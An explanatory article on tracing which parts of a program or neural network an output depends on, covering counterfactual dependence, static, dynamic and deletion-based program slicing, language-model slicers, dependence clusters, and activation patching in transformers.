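# Tracing which parts of a program or neural network an output depends on

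## What does it mean for an output to depend on a part?

Dependence tracing means trying to find out which parts of a system produced a given output. Software engineers do it to find the lines of code that made a program print a wrong total, or to learn what else will change if they change a function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, do it to find which of a language model's internal units led to its answer to a question. An AI product such as a chatbot calls for both kinds of tracing, because a network computes each reply while a much larger body of ordinary code assembles the network's input and processes its output.

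A component is any part of a system whose influence someone wants to trace, such as a statement or function in a program, or a layer or single neuron in a network. Finding which training examples gave a network its present behaviour is a different problem with its own methods.

### Counterfactual dependence

Under the usual, counterfactual definition, an output depends on a component if some change to the component would change the output. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that when two events both happened, the later one causally depends on the earlier one if the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. To judge what would have occurred, Lewis holds the past fixed up to about the moment of the change. Similarly, in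 tracing, an engineer or researcher changes one component partway through a computation, leaves everything before it as it was, and lets everything after it run. This deliberate change is called an intervention.

A program of five lines is enough to show how much the definition leaves open. This one computes the price of posting a parcel from its weight in kilograms:

```
1  price = 10
2  fee = 0
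3  if weight > 20:
4      fee = 5
5  print(price + fee)
```

The program prints a price of 15 for a 30 kg parcel and 10 for an 8 kg parcel. The heavy parcel's price depends on line 4, since changing the fee there to 7 would make the price 17. The light parcel's price does not depend on line 4, because that line never runs for it and changing the fee there would have no effect. Changing the starting fee in line 2 would change the light parcel's price, but the heavy parcel's price would stay at 15 because line 4 overwrites the starting fee.

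The result also depends on what replaces the part. Raising the threshold in line 3 from 20 to 25 leaves the price of the 30 kg parcel at 15, but raising it to 40 lowers the price to 10. Someone who tried only the smaller edit would wrongly conclude that the price of this parcel does not depend on line 3. The choice of output matters too. If one parcel in ten weighs more than 20 kg, deleting line 4 lowers the average price from 10.50 to 10, but it does so by lowering one price in ten by 5 and leaving the others unchanged.

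In *Demystifying Dependence*, Koppel and Jackson (2020) argue that the question "does A depend on B?" is incomplete until the asker names a property of A and says which changes count. In their example, a company puts a wrapper around an analytics library so that its app will not depend on the library, but later switches to another library because the old one uses too much bandwidth. The app's bandwidth use depended on the library even though what the app does never did. The asker has to limit which changes count because almost any line of a program could be changed to one that crashes the whole program, so if such edits are allowed, everything depends on everything. Since the permitted changes reflect what the programmers intend, Koppel and Jackson conclude that the program text alone is generally not enough to determine whether A depends on B. This is a problem for automated tracing, and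 it is hard to see a way around it.

Backups cause a further difficulty. Suppose an app charges a card through one payment service and turns to another if the first fails. The payment would have gone through either way, so on the simple test it did not depend on the service that processed it. Koppel and Jackson adapt a repair by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows a second intervention to compensate for the backup, in this case keeping it switched off while changing the first service. The repair also has odd results. Take a program that sets *a* and *b* to 1, then copies *a* into *x* if *a* is 1 and copies *b* into *x* otherwise. On their definition, the line that sets *b* is a cause of *x* being 1, even though the value of *b* never reached *x*. Koppel and Jackson disagree about whether this is reasonable.

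### The parts of a program

The smallest part of a program that engineers usually trace is the statement, which in the parcel program is a line. A statement can have a data dependence or a control dependence on another. Line 5 has a data dependence on line 1 because it uses the value that line 1 stored. It also has one on line 2 or line 4, whichever set the fee last. Line 4 has a control dependence on line 3 because line 3's condition determines whether line 4 runs. The survey *Unveiling the Power of Intermediate Representations for Static Analysis* (2024) describes how researchers combined both kinds of dependence in one graph, the program dependence graph, and then extended it across functions.

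The extension relies on a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. This map is often uncertain because a program may choose which function to call only while it runs, for instance from the plug-ins a user has installed. An analyst who has only the source code must then allow for every function the program might call.

A static question is about all possible inputs. For example, could line 4 ever affect a parcel's price? An analyst can answer this from the code alone. A dynamic question is about one run, such as whether line 4 affected the price of this particular parcel. Answering it requires the input and a record of what the program did with it. Slicing, the classic method for finding the statements a value depends on, has static and dynamic forms.

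### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the steps in between. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer then adds to the stream twice. With the normalisation steps left out, and *x* for the state of the stream,

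*x*′ = *x* + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, which Zhang and colleagues call the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two multiplications belongs to a neuron. One set of the neuron's weights determines which inputs make it respond, and another determines what it adds to the stream when it does.

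After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt. The values that the heads, neurons and residual stream take on a particular prompt are called activations. These change with the input, as a program's variables do while its source code stays the same.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state of the stream by one more matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *For What Reason?* (2026), for example, compares "able" with "unable". If the difference is *d*, the correct token is e^*d* times as likely as the wrong one, so a difference of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

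In a standard transformer, every head and every neuron runs on every prompt, whereas a program can skip some of its lines on a given input. Almost every component of the network could affect the output on some input, so the static question of whether it can is of little use here. Tracing in networks is mostly dynamic, meaning that it concerns a particular prompt, or else it concerns an average over a chosen set of prompts.

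### Observation and intervention

An output may not depend on the conditions that correlate with it. Koppel and Jackson give an example from the Cooperative Bug Isolation project, in which Liblit and Aiken released programs that recorded which conditions held during each user's run, then looked for conditions that correlated with crashes. The strongest correlates were often just signs of a large input, since large inputs are more likely to contain unusual cases.

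It is easy to make the same mistake with neural networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to separate three claims. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then information about refusal is present there, but it might be a by-product of something earlier that the model uses instead. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal, at least over the prompts in the test. Neither finding shows whether a given change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it failed to refuse, because an average over prompts can hide what happens on each one, as the average price did with the parcels.

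To check the single-prompt claim, a researcher can run the prompt again with a new vector in place, but must first know which vector to use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks are unusually convenient for such experiments, because the researcher knows the whole causal structure, down to each parameter, and can intervene anywhere. However, the researcher does not know what the parts mean. The claim "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", for example, does not specify which vector to insert. Joshi and colleagues regard most claims of that sort as unverified.

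Interventions can also mislead when they create an impossible state. In Koppel and Jackson's example, crashes are correlated with strings longer than 1,000 characters. If an engineer tests this by changing a string's stored length without lengthening the string itself, the program will crash whether or not length has anything to do with the bug.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when someone removes the component, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Its test for sufficiency is weaker than its definition because the rest of the network stays active during the test. The researcher runs the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, inserts the component's activation from a run that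 had it, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

*PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher replaces one activation with the corresponding activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the new activation was sufficient to produce the Paris answer in the Colosseum prompt, which already supplied the grammar and the expectation of a place.

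*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with two imaginary circuits that neither property implies the other. In one circuit, the output needs both parts, A and B, while in the other either part is enough.

| Circuit | Remove A from a working run | Restore A alone in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The output fails | The output still fails |
| A or B | The output survives | The output returns |

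A researcher who only removes parts one at a time will find A and B in the first circuit but miss both in the second, while one who only restores parts will find them only in the second.

### Direct and total effect

Removing a component also changes what later components receive. Suppose component A adds 10 to the logit of the right answer. A later component B, which takes A's output as part of its input, adds 2, so the logit is 12. If a researcher sets A's output to zero, B's input changes and its contribution rises from 2 to 9, so the logit falls from 12 to 9.

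The total effect of removing A is −3, the change after all the consequences have run through the network. The direct effect is −10, the change when A goes to zero and B stays at its original value of 2. The indirect effect is +7, the change when A stays at 10 and only B moves to the value it takes when A is removed. To measure the direct effect of an attention head, *Successor Heads* (2023) subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the very end of the model and adds the replacement there, where the change cannot affect any later component. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the logit is a sum of contributions, and McGrath and colleagues hold the final normalisation step constant to preserve this.

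The numbers in the example are invented, but their proportions are plausible. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, because what they compute reaches the output through later layers. Which effect to report depends on the question. The direct effect describes what a component itself contributed in the actual run, and the total effect describes what would happen without it. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for an answer belongs to the layer that normally produces it or to the layers that compensate when that layer is ablated.

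### Over- and under-approximation

A tracing method over-approximates when it includes components that do not affect the output, and under-approximates when it misses components that do. Which error is worse depends on the task. An engineer about to delete a function can tolerate a list that is too long, but a missed dependence can break the product. For someone hunting a single bug, a list of half the codebase is little help.

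Static analysis of code tends to list too many dependencies, by design. No algorithm can work out, for every program, exactly which statements can affect a value, so a cautious tool keeps every link that it cannot rule out. Its list for the parcel price will include line 4, which has no effect on the price of an 8 kg parcel. An engineer who tests only that parcel and applies the result to the whole program will list too few dependencies.

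In a neural network, the choice of replacement value can determine whether a test wrongly finds a dependence or misses a real one. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the activations behind "The Colosseum is in" carry several facts, including that the sentence is in English and that it concerns a particular landmark. Zeroing an activation removes all of them, so a component that only tracks the language may look like part of the model's geographical knowledge. Replacing the activation with one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the language, which is far more precise. But a component that does the same thing for both landmarks will then show no effect, even if the model could not answer without it.

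## How is the code behind a value found?

When a program prints a wrong number, most of its code usually has nothing to do with that number. Program slicing keeps only the statements that could have affected it. In *Program Slicing*, Mark Weiser (1981) defined the method and argued that programmers already use it in their heads. He gave 21 experienced programmers three short programs to debug, then showed them fragments of code with the variables renamed and asked which ones the programs had contained. They recognised the slice for the bug in almost half of the cases, although its statements were scattered through the program. They recognised blocks of neighbouring lines about as often, and a slice unrelated to the bug much less often.

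A slicing criterion names a statement and one or more variables. For example, (10, `total`) refers to the value of `total` just before line 10 runs, or the sequence of values if line 10 runs several times. A slice for a criterion is the original program with zero or more statements deleted, provided it still produces the same values at the criterion on every input for which the original halts. The whole program meets this definition, but it isn't a useful slice.

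### Static slicing

This program extends the parcel example with tax and insurance. Its inputs are the parcel's weight and value.

```
 1  def add_tax(amount):
 2      return amount * 1.2
 3  price = 10
 4  fee = 0
 5  if weight > 20:
 6      fee = 5
 7  premium = value * 0.01
 8  total = add_tax(price + fee)
 9  insurance = add_tax(premium)
10  print(total)
11  print(insurance)
```

To slice on `total` at line 10, a static slicer builds the program dependence graph, which has a node for each statement and an edge for each data or control dependence, then follows the edges backwards from line 10. Line 10 prints `total`, which line 8 stored, so the slicer adds line 8 to the slice. Line 8 uses `price`, which comes from line 3, and `fee`, which comes from line 4 or line 6. The slicer adds line 3 and both fee lines, because a static slice has to be correct for both light and heavy parcels. It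 also adds line 5 through a control edge, because line 6 runs only when the condition in line 5 is true. Line 5 reads the weight, which is an input, so the search stops there.

Once the graph is built, slicing means finding every node that has a path to the criterion. Weiser's original algorithm computed slices without a graph. It moved backwards through the program, keeping a list of variables whose values could still affect the criterion. When it reached a statement that set one of them, it added the statement to the slice and replaced that variable on the list with the ones the statement read. It then added the conditions that controlled those statements, treated the variables in those conditions as new criteria, and repeated the process until it found nothing new.

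The call in line 8 needs more care. The slicer has to enter `add_tax` to find the code that computes the result, and there it finds that line 2 reads `amount`, which came from a caller. But `add_tax` has two callers, and if the slicer follows `amount` back to every call, it will reach line 9 and then line 7, and include the insurance premium in the slice for the postage.

Weiser handled calls by starting a new slice inside the called function, and another in each caller when dependences led out of a function. Slicing a student's compiler of about 500 executable statements on each of its 48 output statements generated another 217 criteria, the starting points for these extra slices. The most accurate version reanalysed callers and called functions until the results stopped changing, but it was so slow that Weiser switched to one that did not distinguish between separate calls.

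The usual solution is the system dependence graph, which joins the graphs of all the functions in a program. *SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Susan Horwitz, Thomas Reps and David Binkley. At each call, the graph has an extra edge from the arguments directly to the result they affect. In the first pass, the slicer uses these edges to cross calls without entering them, and follows dependences from a function to its callers. In the second pass, it enters the called functions but never returns to their callers, so it cannot enter `add_tax` from line 8 and leave through line 9. The finished slice contains lines 1 to 6, line 8 and line 10.

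Following the same edges forwards from a statement gives a forward slice, which contains everything the statement might affect. Engineers use forward slices to estimate the consequences of a change before making it.

### Why no algorithm finds the smallest slice

The slice above is as small as it can be, but if the program also contained the line `price = price * 1`, a slicer that follows dependences would keep it, because the line reads and sets a variable the output depends on. To leave the line out, the slicer would have to analyze what it computes as well as which variables it uses.

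This case is easy to spot, but Weiser argued that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. The paper leaves the details to the reader. One way to fill them in starts with any program Q that needs no input. A second program sets `fee` to 0, reads a number *n*, runs Q for *n* steps, and sets `fee` to 1 if Q has finished by then. This second program always halts. If Q never finishes, the line that sets `fee` to 1 never runs, so the smallest slice on the final value of `fee` leaves it out. If Q does finish, the line has to stay, because a large enough *n* will make it run. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore be used to find out whether Q ever finishes, by checking whether the slice contains that line. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

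Cautious slicers therefore keep more code than necessary, especially when a program uses arrays or pointers. If a program stores a value in element *i* of an array and later reads element *j*, the slicer usually has to allow for *i* and *j* being equal. Calls to code that the slicer cannot analyze add even more, and Weiser's tool treated such a call as if it might read and change every variable within its reach. Weiser's algorithm could also keep too much even with complete information. In one example, it keeps a statement that can affect which branch a loop takes, but only after both branches have run and the choice no longer matters. In early trials the slices of a 380-line program averaged 100 lines, though this figure may not apply to large modern programs.

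### Dynamic slicing

Debugging often means explaining a single failed run, so dynamic slicing uses only the dependences that occurred in that run. *Dynamic Slicing by On-demand Re-execution* (Postolski, Braberman and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic procedure, which Korel and Laski devised. A tool runs the program and records each statement that executes and the memory locations that statement reads and writes. The tool then starts at the criterion, finds the statement that last wrote each value used there, and adds those statements to the slice. It also adds the conditions that caused those statements to run, and repeats the search from each statement it adds.

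For an 8 kg parcel, the record shows that line 8 got its fee from line 4 and that line 6 never ran. The dynamic slice on `total` therefore drops line 6. It also drops line 5, since no statement in the slice ran because of that condition. Dropping line 5 is more doubtful. Lowering its threshold to 5 kg would make this parcel incur the fee, so the price does depend on line 5 under the counterfactual definition. The dynamic slice misses this dependence because the condition's only effect was to keep line 6 from running. If the bug is that the threshold is too high, an engineer who reads only the dynamic slice for an undercharged parcel will not find it.

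Dynamic slicing is also hard to scale. A loop that runs a million times adds a million copies of its statements to the record. Library code has to be recorded too, even if nobody wants to see it in the slice, because it may change a value that the program uses later. Postolski and colleagues tried Javaslicer, an established tool, on a performance test of the parser generator Antlr4. The test normally takes less than two seconds, but its trace was 3 GB, which corresponds to over a billion executed instructions at the tool's usual rate. Javaslicer ran out of memory after 15 minutes.

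Their alternative is to run the program several times and record little each time. Static analysis first lists the statements that might have written the values used at the criterion. The tool reruns the program while monitoring only those statements. It adds the ones that did write the values to the slice, along with the conditions that control them. It then looks for statements that might have written the values these statements used, and runs the program again. It stops when a run adds nothing to the slice. With the 8 kg parcel, one run would confirm that line 8 wrote `total`, and a later run would monitor lines 4 and 6 and find that only line 4 had supplied the fee.

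The tool never stores a full trace, so the resources it needs depend mostly on the size of the slice, although each extra run still takes time. On 1,784 slices of seven small Java programs, it was on average 124 times as fast as Javaslicer and needed between three and four runs per slice. It took five minutes on the Antlr4 performance test. On 50 ordinary unit tests from the same project, where there is less execution to record, it was about eight times as fast. The advantage shrinks as slices grow, and it was smallest where the slice contained every statement that ran. The program must also behave the same way on every run, so one that depends on the clock or on network traffic would need a way to replay the original run.

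*Focused Dynamic Slicing for Large Applications using an Abstract Memory-Model* (Soifer, Garbervetsky and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool, DynAbs, that still uses a single run but records only which blocks of code executed. DynAbs works out from the source code which objects each statement could have accessed. It can leave libraries out of the record if it assumes that a library call may have changed anything reachable from its arguments. This makes some slices larger than necessary, but DynAbs could slice test results in large parts of PowerShell and of Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, in a few minutes at most.

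### Slicing by deletion

These methods all have to analyse the code, and an analyser for Java is no help with a Python script that calls the Java program. Large systems often mix several languages and may include libraries for which nobody has the source. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *ORBS*, got round this by taking Weiser's definition literally. Their tool, whose name is short for observation-based slicing, deletes lines and checks whether the value changes. It works as follows:

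1. Insert a line just before the criterion that writes the variable's value to a file. Build the system, run it on every test input, and save the sequence of values.
2. Start at the last line of the code. Delete it and rebuild. If the build fails, delete the line above it too, and then a third line if necessary.
3. If none of these deletions builds, restore the lines and move up by one.
4. If one does build, run all the tests again. If the values match the saved ones, keep the deletion and carry on from the line above the gap. If they differ, restore the lines and move up by one.
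5. On reaching the top, start again from the bottom. Stop after a pass that deletes nothing.

The tool uses a window of up to three lines because some lines can only be deleted together. For example, a condition may end in an opening brace, followed by a print statement and then a closing brace on its own line. Deleting either brace alone breaks the build, but the tool can delete all three lines at once. If there are more statements between the braces, the first pass deletes those, and the second pass deletes the two lines with braces, which are now adjacent. The tool works from the bottom up because programs usually set a variable before they use it, so the uses may already be gone when the tool reaches the line that sets it.

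The method tests each deletion on the code left by earlier ones, so the final slice has passed every test. An older method, critical slicing, tests the deletion of each line separately, so its final slice may fail. Binkley and colleagues also tried versions based on delta debugging, which deletes large chunks first and then smaller ones, but these needed about ten times as much computation.

The paper's small example has programs in three languages. A C program prints either the decimal separator or the currency symbol from the computer's language settings. A Python script runs the C program to get both, combines them with two pieces of text from the user, and passes the result to a Java program, which counts the dots and the digits. The criterion is the number of dots where the Java program prints it. ORBS deleted 22 of the 48 lines, using 132 compilations and 36 runs. It removed the Java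 code that counts digits, the C code for the currency symbol and the Python line that gets the symbol. The remaining code runs through all three languages, from the decimal separator to the number of dots.

In a larger test, Binkley and colleagues ran ORBS on bash, a command-line shell with 118,167 source lines in 1,153 files and eight languages. They knew of no other slicer that could handle it. They watched a variable in the function that converts text to integers while running bash's arithmetic tests, which reached that point 80,425 times. They let ORBS delete lines from two files, one that handles variables and one that defines the shell's grammar.

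| Bash study | |
|---|---|
| Lines in the two files | 10,804 |
| Lines deleted | 9,417 |
| Compilations | 42,793 |
| Test runs | 5,370 |
| Processor time | 359 minutes |

The paper describes this as taking almost six hours on a standard PC, though the elapsed time was nearly eleven. A parallel version that tries windows of different sizes at the same time took a little over three hours. Some of the deleted lines were comments or blank, but even excluding those, the slice is 17% of the original code. The deleted code may still matter to arithmetic in bash, because fewer than half of the two files' executable lines ran during the tests, and ORBS can delete an unused line whenever the program still builds without it. ORBS can also keep lines that have no effect. When the researchers added a file that the tests never used, six of its lines survived because other code referred to them and the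 build failed without them.

ORBS guarantees that the slice gives the same values as the original on the chosen tests, in the environment where ORBS ran, but not on other inputs. When the researchers compared only the first 100 values instead of all 80,425, ORBS deleted another 510 lines, all of which had mattered either to a later value or to building the program at that stage. Changing the compiler, or just its settings, could make a finished slice crash.

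The three-language example shows how easily this can happen. Its slice no longer contains the C program's call to `setlocale`, which loads the computer's language settings. The output depends on that call, but the test could not detect this because deleting the call evidently made no difference to the count on the test machine. On a computer set to German, the original program would use a comma as its decimal separator, while the slice would use C's default, a dot, so the two would count different numbers of dots.

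### Slices from language models

Slicing is now also used to reduce the amount of irrelevant code in prompts for language models. *CausalRepair* (2026), a system for fixing bugs, selects code for its model by taking a static slice of the failing test and a dynamic slice of the program under test. Other researchers use language models to produce the slices, mainly because conventional slicers need a separate analyser for each language and cannot handle incomplete code.

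SliceMate, which Chang and colleagues built on the general-purpose model GPT-4o, divides slicing among three agents. The first drafts a slice, starting from the function that contains the criterion and adding the functions it calls. The second looks for missing and unnecessary statements, and the third makes the repairs. Checking and repair can repeat for up to five rounds. To test the system, eight annotators wrote 2,200 reference slices by hand, 2,000 for programming exercises of about 30 lines and 200 for code from GitHub that averages 2,106 statements.

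He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLICEFORMER*, instead trained a small model of 0.7 billion parameters to slice. During pretraining, it learned to reorder statements that do not depend on one another and to fill in masked code by tracing where values came from and where they went. It then learned from examples of finished slices. The table gives the share of slices that matched the reference exactly.

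| Slicer | Test programs | Source of reference slices | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SliceMate | Short exercises | Human annotators | 69% | 54% |
| SliceMate | Long GitHub code | Human annotators | 2% | 6% |
| SliceFormer | Short exercises | Conventional slicers | 83% | 92% |
| GPT-5 with prompting | Short exercises | Conventional slicers | 13% | 14% |

SliceFormer's scores, which look best, measure how closely its output matches that of the tools that produced its reference slices. For Java that tool was JavaSlicer, a static slicer unrelated to the dynamic Javaslicer. Chang and colleagues found that JavaSlicer exactly matched their annotators only 30% of the time on short Java exercises. The two studies used different samples, so the figures cannot be combined, but a 92% match with JavaSlicer may be well short of 92% correct. The figures for general-purpose models are probably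 also out of date, since newer models have overtaken both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

An exact match is a strict standard for a long program, because one wrong statement makes the whole slice fail. On the GitHub code, about nine in ten of the statements that SliceMate selected were correct, but it found only about 69% of the relevant statements in Python and 68% in Java. The conventional slicers did worse. JavaSlicer found 37% of the relevant statements in the long Java programs, even though a cautious static slicer should in theory miss none. That theory assumes the tool can follow every call and language feature, but Chang and colleagues found that the conventional tools often failed to trace dependencies between functions and files.

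Neither of the new systems guarantees a correct slice. SliceFormer gives zero probability to any token not in the input program, and it abandons a draft whose structure starts to diverge from the original. These rules stop it from introducing new variable names, but it can still leave out a statement that matters. SliceMate's checks help a great deal. Without them, it found only 40% of the relevant statements in the long Python programs. But the checker is a language model that only reads the slice, and running the slice would be a stronger test. ORBS needs thousands of builds because it searches for a slice, but checking one that a model has already proposed would take one build and one run of the tests, as long as the slice is a complete program.

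## Why does so much of a large codebase seem to matter?

Slicing helps most when the slice is much smaller than the program. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) computed every static slice of 43 C programs, the largest with 136,000 lines. With the study's most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. In the largest program, a slice of that size would leave an engineer with about 45,000 lines to read.

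Slices grew by 50% when the slicer ignored calling context, so that it could enter a function like `add_tax` through one call and leave through another. Slices made of whole functions were 33% larger than slices made of statements. More precise treatment of pointers, record fields and code that can never run had about a tenth as much effect.

Forward and backward slices are exactly the same size on average, because each time one statement affects another, it adds one statement to a slice in each direction. However, Binkley, Harman and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the Impact of Global Variables on Program Dependence and Dependence Clusters*, report from earlier work that forward slices tend to be smaller. A minority of forward slices must therefore be very large to bring up the average. They attribute the difference to control dependence, presumably because one condition can control many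 statements, while each statement sits inside only a few conditions. A planned change will therefore often affect little of the program, but a few changes could affect most of it.

### Dependence clusters

One reason slices are so large is that statements often depend on one another in a circle. This loop adds interest to a balance until the balance reaches a target:

```
1  while balance < target:
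2      interest = balance * 0.05
3      balance = balance + interest
```

Line 2 uses the balance that line 3 set in the previous pass through the loop, and line 3 uses the interest from line 2. Line 1 uses the balance to decide whether the other two lines run again. A slice on any of these lines therefore contains all three. A set of statements that all depend on one another, and that no other statement could join, is called a dependence cluster. The line that sets the starting balance is outside this cluster because nothing in the loop affects it.

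Large clusters are common. *Coherent Clusters in Source Code* (Islam, Krinke and colleagues, 2012) summarises an earlier study of 45 C programs. In 89% of them, a single cluster contained at least a tenth of the program's statements, and in 40%, a single cluster contained more than half. Other researchers have since found large clusters in Java and Cobol systems.

No fast algorithm is known for finding clusters exactly, which makes it impractical for large programs, so researchers look for statements that have the same slice instead. Every statement is in its own slice, so two statements with the same slice must depend on each other. Comparing the contents of all the slices still takes a lot of computation, so the earlier study compared only their sizes, assuming that two slices of exactly the same size are probably the same slice.

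Hamilton (2013), in *Dependence Communities in Source Code*, checked this assumption on 44 programs. In 37 of them, comparing sizes and comparing contents gave the same largest cluster. The two methods gave almost identical largest clusters in three more programs, and clusters with nothing in common in the other four.

The shortcut can also give a misleading picture of a single program. The earlier study found a cluster covering about 90% of the calculator bc, but Hamilton found three large clusters in the same version. Islam and colleagues show how this could happen. When they plotted bc's slices by size, almost 70% seemed to form one plateau, but a closer view showed several groups of slightly different sizes. Some of the largest reported cluster sizes may therefore be too high.

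Comparing slices can also make clusters look too small. In the parcel program, the line inside `add_tax` depends on the insurance premium, and the postage depends on that line, but the postage does not depend on the premium. When a cluster uses a shared function like `add_tax`, the function also depends on its callers outside the cluster. Its statements then have different slices from the rest of the cluster, so the comparison leaves them out.

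This seems to happen often. Hamilton found 23,018 groups of statements with identical slices, but only 5,245 were complete clusters. In each of the other groups, which make up 77% of the total, the statements still all depend on one another, according to the slicer. Hamilton says these groups are not "true" clusters, but they fail the definition only because each is part of a larger cluster.

### Global variables and pointers

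Any function can read or change a global variable, so one such variable can connect otherwise unrelated parts of a program. Binkley and colleagues measured this for 849 global variables in 21 programs. They replaced one variable at a time with a constant, so that `a = g + b` became `a = 0 + b`, and recomputed every slice. The edited program would give wrong results if run, but comparing its slices with the originals shows how much of the dependence passed through `g`.

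Pointers rule out the simpler method of deleting the variable's edges from the dependence graph. A pointer holds the address of another variable. Suppose a program sets `g1` to 42, stores 23 in whichever variable the pointer `p` refers to, and then reads `g1`. If `p` could refer to either `g1` or `g2`, the slicer has to keep both stores, since either might have supplied the value. Without `g2`, `p` could refer only to `g1`, so the second store would always overwrite the first and the slicer could drop the line that stored 42. The presence of `g2` therefore makes the line that reads `g1` depend on the line that sets it to 42, though neither line mentions `g2`.

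Most global variables made little difference. Removing one left 97.4% of the total slice size on average, and 800 of the 849 each accounted for no more than a tenth of it. But about 30 variables, found in 12 of the 21 programs, had a significant effect, and usually one variable in a program mattered much more than the rest. In a quarter of the programs, a single global variable was the sole cause of a cluster.

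Sometimes the reason was careless programming. In pc2c, which translates Pascal into C, functions return their results in a global string, which connects functions that don't need to be connected. Other variables hold something central to the program's task, such as the board in a game. Removing one of these usually made the slices smaller but left the cluster in place, because other variables still held it together. In the assembler fass, however, only the variable for the current instruction connected the code for different kinds of instruction.

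### Linchpin functions and recursion

A function can also hold a cluster together, and researchers call such a component a linchpin. Beszédes, Schrettner and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Investigation of SEA-Based Dependence Cluster Properties*, searched for linchpins in 29 programs by ignoring each function in turn and recomputing the clusters. One of their scores for how clustered a program is was

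(*n* − *d*) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of functions and *d* is the number of different dependence sets those functions have. The score is 1 if every function has the same set and 0 if no two functions do.

In the 13 most clustered programs, removing the most important function lowered the score by 44% on average. In copia, a signal-processing program with 242 functions, removing `scegli` (Italian for "choose") lowered the score by 99%. In the text editor ed, the most important function was the one that carries out the user's commands. Functions like these are hard to avoid because a program has to decide somewhere what to do next.

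The study used a coarse form of dependence, in which one function depends on another if any part of the first could run after the second. A function that prints the last item of a list therefore depends on an earlier one that reads a number from the user, even if it never uses the number. Coarse dependence can be computed fast enough for programs with millions of lines, but it can make programs look more clustered than they are. Binkley, Beszédes and colleagues compared it with ordinary slicing on 20 programs in *Uncovering Dependence Clusters and Linchpin Functions*. The coarse dependence sets were only 11% larger on average than slices made of whole functions, but the number of programs with no visible clusters fell from five with slicing to two with coarse dependence.

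Beszédes and colleagues also applied the coarse method to two very large systems, the C code of the compiler GCC (3.8 million lines) and the C++ code of the browser engine WebKit (1.9 million lines). GCC showed little clustering and WebKit a moderate amount, so a large program isn't necessarily heavily clustered. They speculate that recursion is part of the reason for the difference. To display a web page, WebKit uses several hundred functions that call one another recursively, so each can run both before and after the others. GCC's optimisation steps are more separate. They add that the difference between C and C++ may matter too.

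They found no single linchpin in WebKit. Trying every function would have taken about 70 years on their fastest servers, so they started with the functions that make the most calls, an approach that had found a linchpin in 12 of the 13 highly clustered programs. Removing any one of the top ten had almost no effect. Removing the top 256 together lowered the score by 19%, compared with 0.25% for 256 functions chosen at random. WebKit's large clusters shrank but did not disappear.

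### What analysers leave out

Global variables and ordinary function calls are visible in the source code. Other dependences are much harder for an analyser to follow, and including every possible one can make the slice useless.

With dynamic dispatch, the same call can run different code depending on the object involved. If a shop's program calls `carrier.price(parcel)`, for example, each carrier may have its own version of `price`. An analyser can usually list the versions and include them all, which makes the slice larger. Reflection is worse, because the program chooses a function by name, using text it may have read from a file or built while running. To be safe, the analyser would have to assume that almost any function might run, so a few calls like this would make nearly every slice include almost the whole program.

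Developers of practical analysers therefore often make them skip reflective calls, or follow only those whose targets are named in the source. They make similar compromises for code generated at run time and for calls into libraries written in another language. This keeps slices short enough to read, but the slices miss real dependences. A function reached only through reflection may look unused, and an engineer who trusts the tool may delete it.

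Files and databases cause the same difficulty. One function may write a parcel's weight to a database, and another program may read it the next day, though the two share no variable. An analyser that ignores the database will miss this connection, while one that treats the database as a single variable will connect every write to every later read. Matching the names of tables and columns is more precise, but it fails if the program builds its queries at run time.

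Configuration and the execution environment can change an output while the code stays the same. If the 20 kg threshold for parcels comes from a settings file, editing that file can change the price, but a slice of the source code ends at the line that reads the file. A computer's language settings can also change an output, as they did with the decimal separator in the ORBS example.

A static slice can therefore include code that doesn't affect the output and omit code that does. JavaSlicer's poor results on long programs show that the omissions can be large.

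### How much of the dependence is real?

No tool can produce an exact list of dependences, so it is hard to say what proportion of the reported ones are false. Some in the program barcode clearly are. The program stores a pointer to the encoder for each type of barcode in a global array that it only reads. Each time it produces a barcode, it uses one encoder from start to finish. The slicer cannot rule out a switch between encoders halfway through, so it joins them all into one large cluster. The cluster disappeared when Binkley and colleagues removed the array.

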